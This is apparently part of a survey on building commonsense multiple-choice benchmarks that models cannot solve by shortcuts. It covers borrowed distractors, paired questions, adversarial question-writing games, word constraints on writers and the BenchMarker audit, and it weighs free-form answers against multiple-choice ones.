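The Story Cloze Test showed that people write differently when they have to write something wrong. For Social IQa, Sap and colleagues therefore collected wrong answers that people had written as right answers to a different question about the same situation. In one situation, Alex spills food all over the floor. Some workers wrote what Alex will want to do next, such as "mop up". Others wrote what Alex needed to do beforehand, and their answers, such as "get ready to eat", are wrong for the first question.

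The words in the borrowed answers were about as pleasant, intense and powerful as those in the right answers, with average differences of at most 0.1 standard deviations. Wrong answers that workers had made up differed more from the right ones in pleasantness and power. Borrowing answers requires an extra round of writing for every question.

Some traces remained. The larger BERT scored 45.5% when given only the answers, compared with 33.3% by chance and 66.0% with the full question. The finished test mixes borrowed and made-up wrong answers, so the 45.5% score doesn't show how well borrowing works by itself.

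Borrowing can also create a new trace, because a borrowed answer often concerns the wrong time and a model can learn to reject it for that. "Get ready to eat" is more likely to describe what someone did before a spill than after it, but other borrowed answers may answer a different question from the one asked, whatever the situation was. BERT scored 52.7% when given the question and answers but not the situation.

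### Writing several questions for the same options

*Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022) had workers write other possible endings to short stories that already had one, instead of asking them for wrong answers. Workers who did this well then wrote questions that made one of four endings the best answer. In one story, Cindy puts up a fence to keep groundhogs away from her vegetables. If the question is about the best outcome for her crops, the answer is that no groundhogs climb over and she has a good harvest. If it asks what is most likely when other hungry animals are around, the answer is that something still eats her vegetables.

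Because the options stay the same while the answer changes, a model given only the options has little evidence of which one is correct. After training, DeBERTa-large scored 29.1% with only the options, close to the chance level of 25%. It scored 57.2% on CosmosQA in the same setting.

The word test used on SNLI gave a similar result. In Possible Stories, 12 words were linked to right answers at the 1% significance level, and none remained significant after correction for the number of words tested. In CosmosQA, 421 words were linked at the 1% level, and 84 remained significant after correction. CosmosQA has about eight times as many questions, which makes weak patterns easier to detect, so the word counts exaggerate the difference between the two datasets and the options-only scores are better evidence.

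The balance is still incomplete. Only 6.5% of the stories have four questions with four different answers, so some endings are never right. A more serious weakness is that DeBERTa scored 86.4% without the story and 88.5% with it. Anyone can pick the most positive of four endings without knowing how the story began. The options no longer give the answer away, but the test measures less story understanding than its format suggests.

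The method is expensive. Workers received $1 for two endings and $1.50 for two questions, or roughly $1.50 to $1.75 per question before any checking. That is about five times the full cost of a CommonsenseQA question. Checkers rejected 13.8% of the questions, about half of those because more than one ending fitted.

### Pairs that score only if both answers are right

*COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses pairs of statements that differ in a few words, one true and one false. For example, it is true that a mop is better than a broom for cleaning up spilled milk, but false for spilled cereal. A model can't use the words that appear in both statements to tell which is true, but it can still use the changed words if writers favour certain words in false statements.

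A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both statements correctly. If its accuracy is s on single statements and p on pairs, it gives both statements the same label in a fraction 2(s − p) of the pairs, because doing so is the only way to get exactly one right. The last column below uses this formula.

| Model | Single statements | Both right | Same label for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50% |
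| BERT, smaller version | 51.8% | 12.9% | 78% |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.5% | 45.3% | 36% |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | 71.3% | 51.3% | 40% |
| Humans | 96.5% | 95.0% | 3% |

BERT's paired score shows that it usually ignored the words that determined the answer, whereas its accuracy on single statements looks like guessing. However, a low paired score can also result from unrelated mistakes. A model that made such mistakes and got 71.3% of statements right would get both right in 51% of pairs, almost exactly UnifiedQA's score.

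When Singh and colleagues turned each pair into a two-option question, DeBERTa chose the true statement 70.6% of the time. They think multiple choice makes shortcuts easier to use. But exactly one option is always true, which also helps a model that can rank two statements but not judge each one by itself.

The dataset separates causal statements from comparative ones, which compare two things or actions. After training on one type, DeBERTa did about equally well on single statements of that type (63.6% for causal and 64.5% for comparative), but it got more comparative pairs right (43.9% against 35.5%). When tested on the type it hadn't trained on, it got only 28.3% of comparative pairs and 26.4% of causal pairs right, barely above chance, so much of what it learned was specific to one type. There is no sign that comparative statements are harder in general.

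Most of the work is in writing and checking the statements. Workers received 5 to 10 cents as base pay and a bonus of 50 to 90 cents for each statement that a RoBERTa model got wrong, and three members of the research team checked each sample. The training set must also contain both halves of each pair. With the same number of training statements, DeBERTa got 40.5% of pairs right after training on both halves, but only 19.0% after training on one half.

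### A worked example

Here is an invented question in the style of CommonsenseQA:

Where should Ana leave the butter overnight if she wants it to be hard in the morning?

The options are "inside a cold refrigerator", "kitchen counter", "oven", "garden" and "moon". The first is the answer key.

A writer can first check the options with the question covered. Here, the key is much longer than the other options, and "moon" is an unlikely answer to almost any question. If the writer often makes the right answer longer, a model can learn to pick the longest option. Shortening the key to "refrigerator" and dropping "moon" removes both clues.

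Even if "butter" is the only word of the question left visible, refrigerator is still the obvious choice, because people often keep butter there. The model can therefore choose it without understanding that Ana wants the butter hard. A question writer can make that condition matter by keeping a distractor that would be right under a different condition and writing a second question that it answers correctly.

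| Question | refrigerator | kitchen counter |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wants the butter to be hard in the morning. Where should she leave it overnight? | right | wrong |
| Ana wants the butter to be soft in the morning. Where should she leave it overnight? | wrong | right |

A model that is given only the options, or only the options and "butter", has to give the same answer to both questions. It gets one right, but earns no credit if both must be right for the pair to count. Balanced COPA uses the same principle, but here the two questions differ by a single word.

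One drawback of the rewrite is that it takes two questions to test one piece of knowledge. The chance of guessing correctly also rises from 20% to 50% for each question, or 25% for getting both right. Both questions must go in the same part of the dataset, or a model could train on one and carry its answer over to the other. People may still disagree about the correct answer. In a very cold kitchen, for example, butter stays hard on the counter too, so the writer should specify a warm kitchen or check that people agree.

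### Rewarding writers for beating a model

In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) turned question writing into a game. A player sees two prompts, such as "playing card" and "is capable of", and writes a yes/no question or a statement, for example that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese. A RoBERTa model answers, and the player says whether the answer was right.

A player who writes a question earns five points if the model answers it wrongly, plus four for each prompt used, or three points if the model answers correctly. Other players check the question. The writer loses three points if it fails the check and two if the final answer differs from the writer's.

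The game discourages repetition because the researchers retrained the model on the players' questions five times. A trick that worked should stop earning extra points once the model has learned it. Yes/no questions also have no distractors that could reveal the answer, although words such as "always" or "never" still might.

The game cost $0.17 per finished question, about half as much as the original CommonsenseQA, but only 14,343 of its 144,682 questions made it into the dataset. Rewarding players for beating a model also encourages them to write questions about obscure facts. About a quarter of sampled questions required such facts, for instance whether California and Utah both have a place called Independence. A web search helped greatly with these questions, but it is doubtful that they test common sense.

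| System (2022) | Test score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, not fine-tuned | 52.9% |
| T5-11B | 67.8% |
| UNICORN-11B, which is T5 with earlier training on other commonsense tests | 70.2% |
| T5-11B with one web search result | 73.9% |
| People voting (development set) | 94.1% |

As the model in the game improved, questions also became harder for T5 and UNICORN, so players were not just exploiting faults specific to RoBERTa. The 2022 scores are a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would perform, but researchers still use the test. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), for example, includes it as a test of general reasoning.

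For 60 of the questions, Talmor and colleagues also wrote a group of small variations, such as whether a bird has wings, three wings or only one. UNICORN answered 68.8% of these questions correctly but got every question right in only 18.3% of the groups. With about 5.6 questions per group, it would get roughly 12% of groups fully right if its mistakes were unrelated, so the low group score mostly results from its ordinary error rate.

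### Changing the writers or their words

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test questions. This stops a model from benefiting from one writer's habits, as BERT apparently did on CommonsenseQA. They also suggest testing models on questions from new writers during collection, while there is still time to recruit more people.

The split is easy if the researchers record who wrote each question, but awkward when a few people write most of them. Holding out the questions by CommonsenseQA's most prolific writer would remove 17% of the data from training. It is easier to limit each person's contribution from the start. In Possible Stories, nobody wrote more than 170 questions, and the first two batches had no workers in common. One batch could have served for training and the other for testing, but Ashida and Sugawara split the data by story instead. The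 game's questions are split by topic, and 55 people wrote more than 85% of them.

New writers don't help with habits that most people share, such as using "no" in a contradiction. Researchers can warn workers against such words, or require the opposite. Han, Kim and Oh (2020), in *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, had workers write sentences for natural language inference and include a word that earlier workers had rarely used with the label in question. For a word w and a label c, they measured the association with

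PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

The value is zero if the word is equally common with every label, and negative if it is rarer with this label. For each label, they chose the word with the lowest value among those that appeared more than ten times. A partial-input test then measured how far above chance a classifier scored when it saw only the workers' sentences.

| Instruction to writers | Points above chance | Time for 45 sentences |
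|---|---|---|
| No required word | 18.9 | 23 min 35 s |
| Include a given word | 9.7 | 53 min 15 s |
| Include one of five words | 11.1 | 38 min 30 s |

The required word halved the artefact but more than doubled the writing time, and some workers said they sometimes found the task impossible. Letting writers choose from five words looks like a better compromise, since the artefact score was not significantly higher than with a single word. The experiment had only 15 writers per condition, and nobody has shown that the gain would be as large for commonsense questions. The method also targets only single words.

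### Auditing a test with BenchMarker

Builders need a way to check whether a new method has worked. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, present a tool that uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw:

- **Contamination.** The tool searches the web for the question and its answer, and a model judges whether the same item appears online.
- **Shortcuts.** Three models try to answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. The tool reports a shortcut if the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one.
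- **Writing errors.** Models check the item against 19 rules from education research. For example, there should be one best answer, distractors should be plausible, and options should have similar lengths.

The second check is better than a plain options-only score because it accounts for models that infer the question from the options. One question in the audited benchmarks is "Who has blood and parents?" The word "who" eliminates the options "vein" and "hospital", which breaks a rule against logical clues.

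Balepur and colleagues validated the tool by comparing its judgements with 8,042 human labels, about half of them from an earlier study of exam questions. The table shows the results for research benchmarks, with the best single model for each flaw. Cohen's kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Flaw | Human labels | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
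| Contamination | 229 | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 271 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors | 3,419 | 82% | 0.53 |

Agreement is moderate, which is good enough to compare datasets but not to delete questions automatically. For writing errors, labelling every item flawless would already give 74% agreement. For shortcuts, people only judged whether the guessed question matched the real one, so the validation doesn't show that the models used a shallow clue.

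Luck could also explain some of the tool's results. It found shortcuts in 23% of Social IQa's questions, but if three models guessed independently among three answers, at least two would be right 26% of the time. The 31% it found in HellaSwag is harder to attribute to luck, because the same calculation for four options gives 16%.

The next table compares the average accuracy of ten models on flagged and unflagged questions.

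| Test | Shortcut found | No shortcut found | Two or more writing errors | Fewer than two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 70% | 78% | 77% | 89% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 79% | 78% | – |
| PIQA | 86% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Social IQa | 80% | 80% | 79% | 97% |

Questions labelled as having shortcuts were no easier than the rest, and on three tests they were harder, which is another reason to doubt that the label reliably identifies give-aways. Badly written questions were harder on every test where a comparison was possible, perhaps because many have more than one defensible answer.

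Every HellaSwag question broke at least two rules. This count overstates the problem, because one rule forbids questions in which the options complete a sentence, as they often do in HellaSwag. A builder should therefore look at individual rules instead of the total number broken. Across all 12 benchmarks in the audit, removing questions with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, while removing questions with shortcuts left the ranking unchanged.

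The audit also found that repairs can add new faults. In GoldenSwag, 4% of questions have several right answers, compared with 18% in HellaSwag, but 79% have inconsistent grammar, compared with 68% in HellaSwag. When three language models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new error. It is therefore worth repeating the audit after each round of repairs.

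### Better options or no options?

Removing the answer options removes every trace they contain. It also stops models from using the options to work out an answer they couldn't have produced themselves, which Raman and colleagues found to be a substantial advantage for large reasoning models. Free-form answers better reflect how people use language models outside tests.

A chosen option can also hide poor understanding. Talmor and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for free-form answers to questions it had already answered with yes or no. It answered "Unknown" in 10% of cases, and only 61% of its other answers agreed with its earlier choice. Where the two agreed, only 36.4% of its explanations made sense. If a newer model had the same problem, a yes/no score would hide it too.

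Ashida and Sugawara considered having models write their own answers but noted that these would be hard to evaluate. If Ana wants hard butter, "fridge", "freezer" and "a cool larder" are all reasonable answers, but a program that accepts only "refrigerator" would reject them. People can mark the answers, but they have more to mark with every model tested.

A language model can do the marking more cheaply, but it makes mistakes. If it mismarks a share e of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones, the gap between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. In BenchMarker's validation, the best model disagreed with people 18% of the time about whether two questions meant the same. That error rate would shrink a true gap of five points to about three. Marking short answers is probably easier than comparing questions, but a language model may also favour certain styles of answer,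 which could change the ranking.

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark because the hard decision, which answer is correct, is made when the answer key is written. If the key is wrong, every model is marked against the same mistake. Many commonsense keys, such as "child's room" for the toy car, are the best answer only among the options given. Without options, "on the floor" is just as good. Deleting the options from CommonsenseQA would therefore produce a poor free-form test.

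Paired multiple-choice questions seem better for comparing many models on everyday knowledge, because they remove the most obvious traces and a program can mark them reliably. A smaller set of free-form questions, written to have few acceptable answers and marked by people, could show whether the models can also answer correctly without options to choose from.
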